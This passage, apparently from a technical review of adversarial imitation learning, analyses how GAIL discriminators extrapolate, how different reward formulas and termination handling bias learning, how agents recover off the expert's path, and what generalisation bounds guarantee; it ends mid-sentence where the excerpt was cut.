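The unvisited region contains neither demonstration nor policy data, so the loss does not directly constrain D there. D's value in that region is a by-product of fitting the data elsewhere.

| Region | Where the loss pushes D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated, agent rare | towards 1 | grows without limit | rises to 0 | grows without limit |
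| Agent-only | towards 0 | falls to 0 | falls without limit | falls without limit |
| Unvisited | nowhere | depends on extrapolation | depends on extrapolation | depends on extrapolation |

The regions shift as the policy changes. A pair moves from unvisited to agent-only when the agent first reaches it. If the discriminator trains only on the latest batch, a pair that the agent stops visiting becomes unconstrained again, and updates elsewhere can change its score. A replay buffer prevents this while it holds the old data. Because the discriminator usually takes only a few steps on each new batch, the first reward for a newly reached pair may still be mostly extrapolation.

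### How the network extrapolates

Two lines of research on ordinary classifiers reach opposite conclusions about inputs far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many pieces and is linear on each. Almost any input x, multiplied by ever larger numbers, eventually enters a piece that extends to infinity. There the logit changes at a constant rate, so it goes to plus or minus infinity and D goes to 1 or 0, even if nothing in the training data supports that value. In a network of radial basis functions, whose units respond only near particular points, D instead tends to ½ far from the data.

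*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) measured how image and text networks behave on eight data sets as the inputs become less familiar. The predictions usually drifted towards a constant, close to the best prediction possible without using the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant bias terms largely determined the output. Exceptions included inputs designed to fool the network.

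For a discriminator trained on equal numbers of expert and agent pairs, the best prediction for an unfamiliar pair is D = ½. If the loss instead averages over 200 expert pairs and 50,000 agent pairs together, the best prediction is 0.004. The same pair would receive a GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), of 0.69 in the first case and 0.004 in the second.

The two results are compatible. Hein and colleagues' theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not cover images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes input vectors of length at most one. A robot's joint velocities have no such natural limit, so a ReLU discriminator that takes them as input is more likely to become wrongly confident than one that takes images. With tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, the logit levels off far from the data, but not necessarily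 at zero. Neither group tested discriminators in imitation learning, where half the training data keeps changing.

If the discriminator output ½ in the unvisited region, the agent would earn 0.69 per step there under the GAIL reward, as much as a perfect imitator, and close to nothing in the places it already visits. The agent would therefore have an incentive to go somewhere new, and the next updates would then lower the reward there too. Continued discriminator training corrects extrapolation errors of this kind, although the agent uses some of its experience visiting the affected regions.

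### What a narrow band of reward proves

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built a task small enough to plot the discriminator's output everywhere. State and action are one number each. The expert's actions follow a broken sine wave with a little noise:

a = sin(20πs) + noise, with standard deviation 0.05

Lai and colleagues trained GAIL and their own method, DRAIL, which builds the discriminator from a diffusion model, and plotted each discriminator's output, D, over the whole plane. GAIL's output was high in a narrow band along the wave and low elsewhere, while DRAIL's fell gradually with distance from the wave. They conclude that the GAIL discriminator badly overfitted the demonstrations and so failed to give suitable rewards in unseen states.

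The plot does not establish this, because an ideal discriminator with unlimited data would also produce a narrow band. Suppose the agent visits the same states as the expert but picks actions uniformly between −1 and 1. At a distance d from the wave, the ideal logit is then

z* = 2.77 − 200d²

| Distance from the wave | Ideal logit | Ideal D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
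| 0.2 | −5.2 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | −15.2 | 0.0000002 |

D exceeds one half only in a band of actions 0.24 wide, out of a range of 2. The band is narrow because the expert's actions vary so little. If the expert almost always takes the same action in a given state, any other action is strong evidence that the state-action pair came from the agent.

The held-out gap would be easy to measure here, since the formula can generate new expert pairs. If the discriminator had memorised the demonstrations, its band would also break up into islands around the recorded points. Repeating the experiment with more demonstrations would help distinguish the two cases, because islands should merge as the data grow, while a correct band should stay the same width. Lai and colleagues report neither test, so it is unclear from their experiment how much of the band's narrowness is error.

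Plotting D also hides information that the agent may receive. In the table above, D is practically zero at both 0.2 and 0.3 from the wave, so a plot would show both in the same colour, even though their logits differ by 10. In most of their other tasks, Lai and colleagues trained their GAIL agents on the logit. Such an agent could tell the two distances apart if the real network's logit also keeps falling.

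Their practical point may still hold, because a reward that declines gradually can guide a poor agent back towards the expert even if it estimates the density ratio less accurately. The width of the band therefore doesn't prove accuracy when it is broad or memorisation when it is narrow.

### How the reward formula treats a confident discriminator

The slope of each reward formula with respect to the logit determines how much of a difference in z reaches the agent. Written in terms of z, the GAIL reward is log(1 + eᶻ) and the log D reward is −log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so

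- d/dz [−log(1 − D)] = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) = D
- d/dz [log D] = e⁻ᶻ/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) = 1 − D
- d/dz [log D − log(1 − D)] = (1 − D) + D = 1

Where the discriminator assigns a very high probability that a pair came from the agent, D and the slope of the GAIL reward are both near zero. The log D reward has a slope close to 1 there, and the logit reward has a slope of 1 everywhere.

| Logit | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
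|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.127 | −2.13 | −2 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | −6.00 | −6 |
| −12 | 0.000006 | −12.00 | −12 |

The problem with the GAIL rewards is their relative size. Their small absolute size is not a problem in itself, since many implementations rescale rewards or the quantities they compute from them. Suppose an agent improves from −12 to −6, and occasionally reaches −2 by luck. The step from −6 to −2 increases the GAIL reward 50 times as much as the improvement from −12 to −6, so a few lucky pairs can outweigh steady progress. Under log D, the improvement from −12 to −6 increases the reward more than the step from −6 to −2.

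No reward formula can recover information that is missing from the logit. If the logit is −12 across the whole agent-only region, all three rewards are constant there. If the logit varies for reasons unrelated to the task, log D and the logit reward pass on that variation at nearly full strength, while the GAIL reward suppresses it. A steep reward therefore helps only if the discriminator still ranks poor behaviour correctly.

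Discriminators are often confident when robots learn to move from motion recordings. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that they can quickly become overconfident early in training, when the agent's motion is still far from the recordings. *PDM* (2026), a paper on legged robots, traces the discriminator's early saturation to a few features that easily separate the agent's motion from the recordings.

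Some of these projects replace the classifier's loss. In *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a system for humanoid robots on rough terrain, the discriminator's output y has a target of 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the agent's. Squared error replaces cross-entropy, and the reward is

r = max(0, 1 − ¼(y − 1)²)

The paper states that this combination gives smoother gradients than log-based rewards and does not saturate, but the formula alone cannot explain that. With unlimited data, the output that minimises the squared error is 2D* − 1, where D* is the ideal classifier's output. The reward is then 1 − (1 − D*)², which is about 2D* when D* is small. The GAIL reward is about D* there, so an ideal discriminator would make both equally flat. Any advantage must come from how real networks train. Squared error penalises outputs beyond the target, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as logits grow for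 correctly classified samples, so squared error pushes the network less towards extreme outputs.

### Reward spikes and clipping

As D approaches 1, the GAIL and logit rewards grow without limit, while the log D reward cannot exceed zero. The GAIL reward is 4.6 at D = 0.99 and 13.8 at D = 0.999999.

In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), Wang, Zhu and colleagues blame such spikes for a common training failure. They compared three versions of GAIL with deterministic policies, which choose a single action in each state, and two with stochastic policies, which sample actions from a distribution. They ran each version 11 times on each of three simulated robots, using the GAIL reward. Over 36% of the deterministic runs failed, usually early and without recovery. All the stochastic runs succeeded, but they learned about ten times more slowly. The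 demonstrations contained a million data points, so a shortage of expert data did not cause the failures.

Their remedy, CREDO, caps the reward:

r = min(−log(1 − D), c), with c = 5

The reward cap takes effect when the discriminator's output D exceeds 0.993. With the cap added to one of the deterministic versions, far fewer runs ended with a return near zero, and learning was still about ten times faster than with a stochastic policy. Orsini and colleagues had already varied the maximum reward in their 2021 comparison, so the cap was not a new idea.

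An ideal discriminator would rarely trigger the cap. The ratio ρ_E/ρ_π, averaged over the agent's visits, equals the share of the expert's visits that fall where the agent also goes, so it is at most 1. A GAIL reward of 5 requires a ratio of about 147, so at most about one visit in 147 can receive that much. If rewards this high are common, the discriminator is wrong about the agent's data, perhaps because it has not yet adjusted to a change in the policy or is extrapolating. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), gives a similar account, in which an overconfident discriminator assigns scores near 1 to poor behaviour.

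The theory behind CREDO is less convincing than the experiment. Wang and colleagues treat a deterministic policy as a Gaussian one whose variance shrinks to zero, and argue that the gradient then explodes whenever the agent's action differs from the expert's. Their gradient contains a term that grows as the variance shrinks, but it also contains the probability density that the policy assigns to the expert's action. When the two actions differ by a fixed amount, that density falls exponentially, which outweighs the growing term, so by their formula the gradient should vanish.

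They also offer a proof that the logit reward is safer, because it reaches a given limit at a higher D than the GAIL reward does. With a limit of 5, the thresholds are 0.99326 for the GAIL reward and 0.99331 for the logit reward. A difference this small can hardly explain any improvement in stability.

Their measurements also leave some doubt about the mechanism. In several deterministic runs, a score called P(expert) came very close to 1. The main text defines it as the discriminator's score for the demonstrations, but a caption defines it as the score for the agent's behaviour. If the demonstrations scored near 1, this would be ordinary saturation, and the agent's reward would be near zero instead of enormous. Capping the reward at 5 worked, which favours the spike explanation, since that cap cannot change a reward already close to zero.

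Capping high rewards does not fix the flat part of the GAIL reward at low logits, and limiting the output at both ends adds a second flat part at high logits. *Push the Limit* (2026), a project on humanoid sprinting, passes the discriminator's output x through a tanh function to prevent exploding gradients, and uses the reward exp(tanh(αx)) − e⁻¹. This reward lies between 0 and about 2.35, and it flattens as x becomes very positive or very negative. The choice of α therefore determines the range of scores that can still guide the robot.

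### An automated search for reward formulas

The formula that performed best in the search by Chirra and colleagues, who call the resulting method DAIL, also has two flat ends:

r = ½ · sigmoid(z) · (tanh(z) + 1)

Since ½(tanh(z) + 1) equals sigmoid(2z), this reward is the product of sigmoid(z) and sigmoid(2z). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.25 at z = 0. At z = −2 it is 0.002, less than 1% of its value at zero, whereas the GAIL reward is still at 18% of its value at zero. At very low logits it shrinks like e³ᶻ, compared with eᶻ for the GAIL reward. It should therefore be even worse than the GAIL reward at guiding an agent when the discriminator is confident.

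It did better nonetheless, and the logits that Chirra and colleagues recorded may explain why. In the game used for the search, a large fraction lay between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that they associate with nearly random play. The discriminator was far from saturated, so the flat part of the reward function at low logits removed the reward for random play and left the useful range intact. They suspect that keeping the reward between 0 and 1 also stabilised training, but their ablation suggests that the sharp cut-off mattered more. They tested sigmoid(z) and sigmoid(2z) separately, which have the same limits, and the steeper sigmoid(2z) did better, though not as well as the product of the two.

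The search used one regulariser, a gradient penalty, which limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its input. Chirra and colleagues then tried other regularisers on three small arcade games, including the game used in the search. In the average scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is the expert.

| Discriminator regulariser | GAIL reward | DAIL reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
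| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

DAIL won with three of the five settings. It lost without a regulariser, as one would expect if unregularised discriminators produce more extreme logits, but the evidence for that explanation is thin because both of DAIL's losses come almost entirely from one game, Asterix. Without a regulariser, DAIL was ahead in the other two games.

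On simulated robots, DAIL had a higher mean score than the older formulas but a slightly lower median than the logit reward. A second search on the same game produced formulas with a similar shape, so the result did not depend on a single search. It may still hold only for discriminators whose logits stay in a similar range. Chirra and colleagues note that their formula stays fixed throughout training and suggest one that adapts to the observed logits.

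### A correct ranking with little effect

The robotic Klask experiment by Sohm and colleagues shows the opposite of saturation. When they probed the discriminator, its logit ranked the distances between peg and ball perfectly but varied by only 0.09 over the whole range, which moves D from 0.50 to 0.52. Near z = 0, the GAIL and log D rewards both have a slope of about one half, so staying close to the ball added less than 0.05 to the reward per step under either formula, and 0.09 under the logit reward. The discriminator's average loss was about 0.68, barely below the 0.69 it would get from outputting one half every time.

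The trained agent mostly drifted towards the centre. In games against a copy of itself, it scored 0.116 goals per episode, compared with 0.102 for a cloned policy. A peg falling into a goal ended 20% of its episodes, compared with 16% for the cloned policy. These figures come from one trained policy per method, so another training run could give different results.

Reinforcement learning can exploit small differences in reward if little else varies, so a small range does not by itself make a reward useless. Whether the 0.09 for distance is too small depends on how much the logit changes with everything else, which the probe did not measure. The most obvious other influence is the agent's much higher speed limit, which is why Sohm and colleagues present the probe only as a test of how sensitive the discriminator is to the state. Varying the commanded speed in the same way, with the positions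 fixed, would show whether speed affected the reward more than distance did.

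## What happens to the policy when it leaves the expert's path

An agent that makes a mistake enters a state that the demonstrations do not contain. If the discriminator confidently attributes that whole region to the agent, the GAIL reward there is low and almost the same for every action. A step back towards the expert's path then earns the same immediate reward as a step further away, and the two differ only in what comes later. (The log D and logit rewards can still separate them if the logit ranks them correctly.)

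Reinforcement learning deals with delayed rewards through a value function V(s), an estimate of the return the agent will collect from state s onwards. The worth of an action is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s′)

where s′ is the next state. When r is the same for all actions, their ranking depends on V alone. The agent therefore finds its way back only if V is higher at the states that lead back. V becomes higher there after the agent has returned from some of them, or if the network happens to generalise correctly from similar states.

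### A corridor with a narrow reward

Suppose the agent moves along a corridor, receives a reward of 1 for each step on the expert's path and 0 elsewhere, and discounts by 0.95 per step. Staying on the path forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the agent starts k steps away, goes straight back and then stays on the path, its return is 0.95ᵏ × 20.

| Steps from the path | Value of returning directly | Value if the first step is wrong | Chance of k right moves in a row |
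|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 17.1 | 50% |
| 5 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 3% |
| 10 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 7.2 | 6.5 | one in a million |

The policy receives no reward while it stays off the expert's path, so returning is optimal from any distance. A reward confined to a narrow band around the demonstrations therefore does not rule out recovery. A wrong first step reduces the value by about 10% at every distance, a difference that a learning algorithm can detect once it has a good estimate of V.

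That estimate is hard to get because, until the agent has returned to the path once, V is zero at every state off the path and both actions look equally good. The last column gives the chance that an agent choosing at random between two actions makes every move correctly. This chance matters most when one wrong move ruins the attempt, as when a robot falls. In a corridor where a wrong move only sets the agent back a step, an agent that starts 20 steps away and moves at random for 1,000 steps reaches the path about half the time. How hard it is to discover a way back therefore depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as the distance.

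The agent can also learn to return by working outwards from the path. When it drifts one step away, it needs only one lucky move to get back, and V then rises at the state it returned from. From two steps away, it again needs only one lucky move, this time to a state where V has already risen. This is probably why GAIL often copes with a narrow reward. Learning outwards helps much less when a push or an unusual starting position puts the agent 20 steps away at once.

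### Finding the way back

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces small test environments that each isolate one ability. In its Branching task, the agent must make ten correct binary choices in a row, and any wrong choice leads to a dead end. A random agent succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. Methods that learn from demonstrations still tended to do well, because the demonstrations contain every intermediate state and the learned reward can reinforce each correct choice separately. An agent far from the demonstrated path doesn't have these intermediate rewards to guide it.

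*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a worst-case example, a binary tree in which the expert always goes left. During training, the learned reward can wrongly place a bonus on a random leaf, and the agent may have to search exponentially many leaves to find it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that traditional inverse reinforcement learning can need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Starting the agent's episodes at states from the demonstrations makes this number polynomial in each round. But an agent that always starts on the expert's path gets little practice at returning to it, and the same paper shows that errors can then grow with the square of the task's length. Its practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes starts from demonstration states with starts from the task's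 usual initial states.

A simpler aid, also used in the TRAIL experiments, is to copy the demonstrations into the agent's own replay buffer. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) proposes this so that the value function learns about the expert's states before the agent has reached them. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that, on four simulated robots, agents with expert data in the buffer reached 90% of the expert's performance after 140 to 299 rounds of 5,000 steps, significantly faster than agents without it.

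Orsini and colleagues found only very minor gains from the same trick. Where it helped, the best mixture usually contained 16 to 64 times more agent data than expert data, and on the humanoid even one expert pair per 256 agent pairs significantly hurt performance. They suspect that an overfitted discriminator gives the expert's pairs too much reward. The corridor suggests a further limit. Expert data can quickly raise V to 20 on the path, but they contain no information about which step leads onto the path from outside it.

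### How visits correct the reward

When the discriminator gives an unvisited state too much reward, the agent is likely to go there, and its visits become negative examples that lower the reward. Training corrects larger errors faster, since it pushes D down nine times as hard for a state-action pair with D = 0.9 as for one with D = 0.1.

This feedback corrects values of D that are too high, but not values that are too low. Suppose the expert would sometimes visit a state that the recordings lack, such as the middle of a recovery from a stumble. If D is too low there, the agent's visits lower it further. Freire and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in a method that learns its reward from human comparisons of the agent's attempts. The agent avoids states with wrongly low rewards, so people never get the chance to correct them. A visit would help in that method, but in GAIL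 only new expert data, or generalisation from existing data, can raise the reward.

Even errors in the repairable direction can persist because the value function changes more slowly than the reward. Off-policy algorithms usually compute their learning targets from a second, slowly changing copy of the value network. In one of the algorithms that Orsini and colleagues tested, each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current network. At that rate, the copy takes about 138 updates to close half the gap, even if the current network is already correct. Meanwhile, the agent may keep heading for a state whose reward has already fallen.

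Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, measured a similar lag in MPAIL2, which teaches robot arms from recordings without action labels. The learned reward changed quickly early in training and then settled. While it was changing, the policy lagged behind the best plan under the current reward, and the lag was larger when the reward changed faster.

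Training with stale or untrained networks can make a good agent leave the expert's path. Orsini and colleagues started some agents from a policy pretrained by behavioural cloning. Performance usually deteriorated quickly because the first updates relied on a discriminator and value network that were still random. In most environments, pretraining helped very little overall.

Old data in the replay buffer slow the correction of new errors, but they also preserve the contrast between good and bad behaviour. In a buffer of a million pairs, the newest 1,000 make up 0.1%, so most batches of 256 contain none of them. To see the benefit, suppose the agent now imitates the expert perfectly, while 90% of the buffer comes from earlier behaviour far from the expert's path. On the path, the ideal D is then 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91 and the GAIL reward is 2.40, compared with 0.69 if the discriminator used only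 current data. Han and colleagues train the reward of MPAIL2 on all past interactions because, they say, a reward trained only on current data converges to a constant. Orsini and colleagues' large-scale study supports this choice, as its best results came with the largest buffers of negative examples.

Negative examples may fail to correct the reward when the discriminator treats unfamiliar states like demonstrated ones. In InitShift, another task from Freire and colleagues, the expert starts at the root of a small tree and always chooses action 1. The agent starts on a different branch, where action 1 leads to a penalty and the expert's later states are out of reach. Methods that learned a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random because the reward favoured action 1 everywhere. Methods whose reward depended only on the state came closer to random performance. There were 500,000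 expert steps, as many as training steps, so the cause was missing coverage rather than a small sample.

Once training ends, the agent's visits to new states no longer update the reward or the policy, so errors in those states go uncorrected. Both must generalise from what they learned during training.

### When it pays to end the episode, or to prolong it

Leaving the expert's path often ends the episode, as when a walking robot falls. Most implementations then count all later rewards as zero, which favors ending the episode early if the agent would otherwise receive negative rewards and prolonging it if they would be positive.

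Suppose a robot can walk for 1,000 steps or fall after 10, with a discount factor of 0.99. The discriminator recognises the fall almost perfectly, with D = 0.01 on each of the 10 steps. The table compares the returns from falling with those of a perfect imitator (D = 0.5) and a mediocre one (D = 0.3).

| Behaviour | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on, D = 0.5 | 69.3 | −69.3 | 0 |
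| Walks on, D = 0.3 | 35.7 | −120.4 | −84.7 |
| Falls after 10 steps, D = 0.01 | 0.1 | −44.0 | −43.9 |

With the log D reward, falling gives a higher return than imitating the expert perfectly, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the fall. The logit reward favours walking for the perfect imitator but falling for the mediocre one. In this example, it switches from favouring falling to favouring walking at about D = 0.39, so an agent may learn to fall before it learns to walk. The GAIL reward always favours walking.

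When the agent should finish a task, the GAIL reward causes the opposite problem. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The agent moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of each data set, so D = 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. The final step makes up half of the expert's data and a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The step back earns nothing. With a discount of 0.99, the detour returns 2.44, more than the 1.78 from the expert's route.

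More negative examples do not remove this incentive. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the agent's data however many times it loops, so the reward for that step stays at 0.69. Looping forever is worth about 35. The reward for finishing rises as finishing becomes rarer, but it is still only 4.6 at 100 loops per episode.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) reaches a similar result with an idealised discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for each expert action and zero for any other. Looping near the end of the task yields a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor exceeds 0.618, and most values used in practice are close to 1. If the discriminator instead gives a penalty of the same size for each non-expert action, as a symmetric version of the logit reward would, looping is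 never better than finishing.

These biases can make a learned reward look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at one half for every pair, so the reward was a constant 0.69 and contained no information about the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000 on Hopper, the one-legged robot, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Jena and colleagues found the opposite bias in simple grid mazes, where a constant negative reward was enough to teach agents to reach the exit.

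The bias even depends on the implementation of GAIL. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations on two tasks, one in which the agent should prolong the episode and one in which it should end it. Two implementations matched the expert when long episodes were correct and did worse than random when short ones were, while the third did the reverse.

### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

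Kostrikov and colleagues remove the bias by learning what the end of an episode is worth. After a terminal state, the episode continues in an artificial absorbing state, which always leads back to itself. An extra input marks this state, and all its other inputs are zero. The discriminator trains on it like any other state, so the return at the final step T becomes

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing) + γ² r(absorbing) + …

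In the walking example, the demonstrations contain no falls, so the absorbing state appears only in the agent's data. If D is 0.01 there too, falling gives a return of about −460 under both log D and the logit reward, and even the mediocre imitator does better by staying upright. In the three-state example, both the expert and the agent end at the goal. If D is about one half in the absorbing state, the agent earns 0.69 on every step after finishing, but only on every second step if it stays in the loop.

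Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction by training a simulated arm to reach a block or push one block next to another, using 600 human demonstrations. The agent learned quickly with the correction but failed completely with the GAIL reward and no absorbing state.

Orsini and colleagues later tested the correction in a much larger experiment, with more than 250,000 agents. Longer episodes went with better behaviour in five of their ten tasks: four walking robots and a hand that had to turn a pen without dropping it. On these tasks, the GAIL reward had a large lead and log D usually did worst, but the lead disappeared once the agents had absorbing states. With demonstrations from trained agents, log D then did almost as well as the logit reward, and the GAIL reward lagged on the humanoid and the pen. Much of the GAIL reward's apparent strength on such benchmarks therefore came from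 a bonus for staying alive. Because the study varied dozens of other settings at random, this result is unlikely to depend on one choice of algorithm.

The same bias probably explains why the logit reward did poorly on the arcade games in the 2025 experiments by Chirra and colleagues. They fixed the length of all robot episodes at 1,000 steps, which removes the bias, but let the games end early because fixing their length hurt performance.

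Absorbing states have a weakness when an episode can end in several ways. Since all inputs except the marker are zero, the absorbing state after breaking a glass is identical to the one after picking it up. The discriminator can penalise the step that broke the glass, but with a discount of 0.99 the rewards that follow together count 99 times as much as that step's reward. Jena and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where opening the wrong door or touching lava also ended the episode. Both log D and their version of the absorbing-state method settled on poor policies, while the logit reward did better. The tests used only three random seeds and an on-policy reimplementation, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A separate marker for each kind of ending might solve the problem where the software can distinguish the endings.

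### Does the reward or the policy fail to generalise?

An agent that fails far from the demonstrations may have a useless reward there, or a useful reward that its policy never learned to follow. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared GAIL with MPAIL, which has no policy network. At every step, MPAIL samples 512 sequences of ten actions and predicts where each would lead. It scores each sequence with the discriminator's logit plus a learned value for the final state, then acts on a weighted average that favours the best sequences.

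Both methods learned from four demonstrations to drive a simulated car to a goal about 14 m away. During training, the car started in a 1 × 1 m square. For the test, Han and colleagues placed cars facing random directions across a 40 × 40 m square and ran each for 100 steps. The planner brought the car to the goal from many more starting points than GAIL's policy did. Some of GAIL's cars started close to the demonstrated route but facing away from the goal, and stayed near where they began.

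The planner looked at most 3 m ahead, so the learned scores must have given useful guidance well outside the demonstrations. A car could travel only about 30 m in 100 steps, so those that started in the farthest corner, 42 m from the goal, could not have reached it under any policy. Part of the planner's advantage might come from its built-in model of how a car moves, so Han and colleagues repeated the test with a model learned entirely during training. The cars took longer routes but still did clearly better than GAIL's.

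We cannot tell from this test alone what caused the failure, because MPAIL and GAIL also learned different rewards and value functions. A second experiment with a small real car separates the possible causes better. Han and colleagues trained both methods in simulation from one recorded drive and added a third version that planned with GAIL's reward. The table gives each method's distance from the recorded track over its best five laps.

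| Method | Mean error (m) | Largest error (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | 0.56 | 1.29 | 0.37 |
| Planning with GAIL's reward | 0.37 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| MPAIL | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Replacing the policy with a planner reduced the mean error by a third, so GAIL's reward contained information that its policy had not used. But the largest error hardly changed, and the car drove more slowly. MPAIL, which trains its reward alongside the planner, did much better, so both GAIL's policy and its reward seem to have contributed to the errors. Planning with GAIL's value function, alone or together with the reward, produced worse driving, and the car often went in circles.

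Han and colleagues' ablation suggests that the value function accounts for much of MPAIL's success in the navigation test, which they interpret as evidence that the learned reward generalises better than a policy. When they removed the value function and planned with the discriminator alone, cars that left the demonstrated region returned only if they happened to sample a way back. The discriminator gave no significant signal for returning. The same problem arises in the corridor, where a planner that looks ten steps ahead from 20 steps away finds no reward in any plan and needs V to choose between them.

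MPAIL2, the successor to MPAIL, shows how such recovery can develop during training on a real robot. Its reward is a score with a gradient penalty instead of a classifier's output, so the results apply only partly to GAIL. Early in training, an arm that missed its grasp continued the demonstrated motion, as a cloned policy does. After about ten minutes, it began retrying the grasp before continuing. In under 40 minutes, it learned to pick up and place an object with 82% success at its best checkpoint, compared with 12% for cloning. Without the planner, the success rate was 16%.

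Han and colleagues found that the planner initially succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the policy trained alongside it, but that the policy did better once the reward had settled. On familiar states, then, much of the policy's weakness came from lagging behind a changing reward. The navigation test, however, began far outside the training region, where more training time would not necessarily have helped GAIL's policy.

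## What statistical theory guarantees from few demonstrations

In a continuous space, even the expert's own policy has the maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence from a finite set of demonstrations. Theorems about adversarial imitation therefore use weaker distances, which count only the differences that a particular set of discriminators can detect. These theorems show when imitation from a sample can work, but they guarantee little at the sample sizes typical of GAIL.

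### Distances for a limited discriminator

Let F be a set of functions that assign a number to each state-action pair, such as all the functions that a certain neural network can compute. The distance between two occupancy measures under F is the largest difference in averages that any function in F produces:

d_F(ρ_E, ρ_π) = max over f in F:  E_{ρ_E}[f(s,a)] − E_{ρ_π}[f(s,a)]

If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, this distance has the same problem as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. One of those functions is 1 on the recorded pairs and −1 everywhere else, so the distance between the expert and its own sample is 2, the maximum.

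With a smaller class, by contrast, the distance can shrink as recordings are added. Suppose a state-action pair is a single number and F contains only step functions, which are 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, and their negatives. The distance between the expert and its sample then averages about 0.06 with 200 independent recordings and about 0.03 with 800.

For a single function chosen in advance, the sample average approaches the true average as the sample grows. But a discriminator is chosen after the sample is collected, so it can exploit the sample's peculiarities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains how limiting the class of possible discriminators restricts this. A finite list of functions can approximate every function in a limited class, and with enough data, probably none of the functions on the list will have a misleading sample average. The number of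 samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of discriminator parameters. This argument does not apply to the class of all functions on a continuous space, because no finite list can approximate every function in it.

Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class can fit noise. Give each of n recorded pairs a random label σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the function in F that agrees best with the labels. The complexity is the average of that best agreement over many random labellings:

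R(F) = average over labels of [max over f in F:  (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(sᵢ,aᵢ)]

A network with outputs between −1 and 1 that can memorise any labelling has a complexity of 1. A single fixed function has a complexity of 0, because its agreements and disagreements cancel on average. For a class of 1,000 fixed functions with outputs in the same range, the complexity on 200 pairs is at most 0.26.

### Two bounds from 2020

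Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, bound the distance between the expert and the trained agent. With probability at least 1 − δ,

d_F(ρ_E, ρ_π) ≤ A + 2R_E(F) + 2R_π(F) + 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/n) + ε

- A is the smallest distance from the recordings that any available policy can achieve.
- R_E(F) and R_π(F) are the complexities of the discriminator class on n expert pairs and n agent pairs.
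- Δ is the largest absolute value that a discriminator can output.
- ε is the amount by which training falls short of the best available policy.

The bound assumes that the recorded pairs are independent. With Δ = 1, a 5% chance of failure and 200 expert pairs, the number in Ho and Ermon's smallest experiments, the square-root term alone is 1.63, while the largest possible distance is 2. Reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 53,000 pairs. If the discriminator can memorise any labelling of both samples, the two complexity terms add up to 4, so the bound is useless.

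A second theorem in the same paper turns this distance into a difference in return:

V_E − V_π ≤ ‖r‖_F / (1 − γ) × (the right-hand side above)

V is the expected return under the true reward r, which the agent never observes. The factor ‖r‖_F is the smallest sum of absolute weights needed to write r as a constant plus a weighted sum of discriminators in F. If r can't be written this way, the theorem doesn't apply.

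The bound for GAIL grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the task. The corresponding bound for behavioural cloning grows with the square of that length, and Xu, Li and Yu give an example in which the error itself grows that fast. At γ = 0.99 the two factors are 100 and 10,000. But they multiply different kinds of error, so Xu, Li and Yu don't conclude that GAIL is always better.

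Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, drop the assumption of independent pairs. Consecutive states in a recording resemble each other, so N trajectories of T steps contain less information than NT independent pairs. Their theorem divides NT by a factor ζ, which is larger when the expert's behaviour takes longer to become unrelated to its past. With n_eff = NT/ζ,

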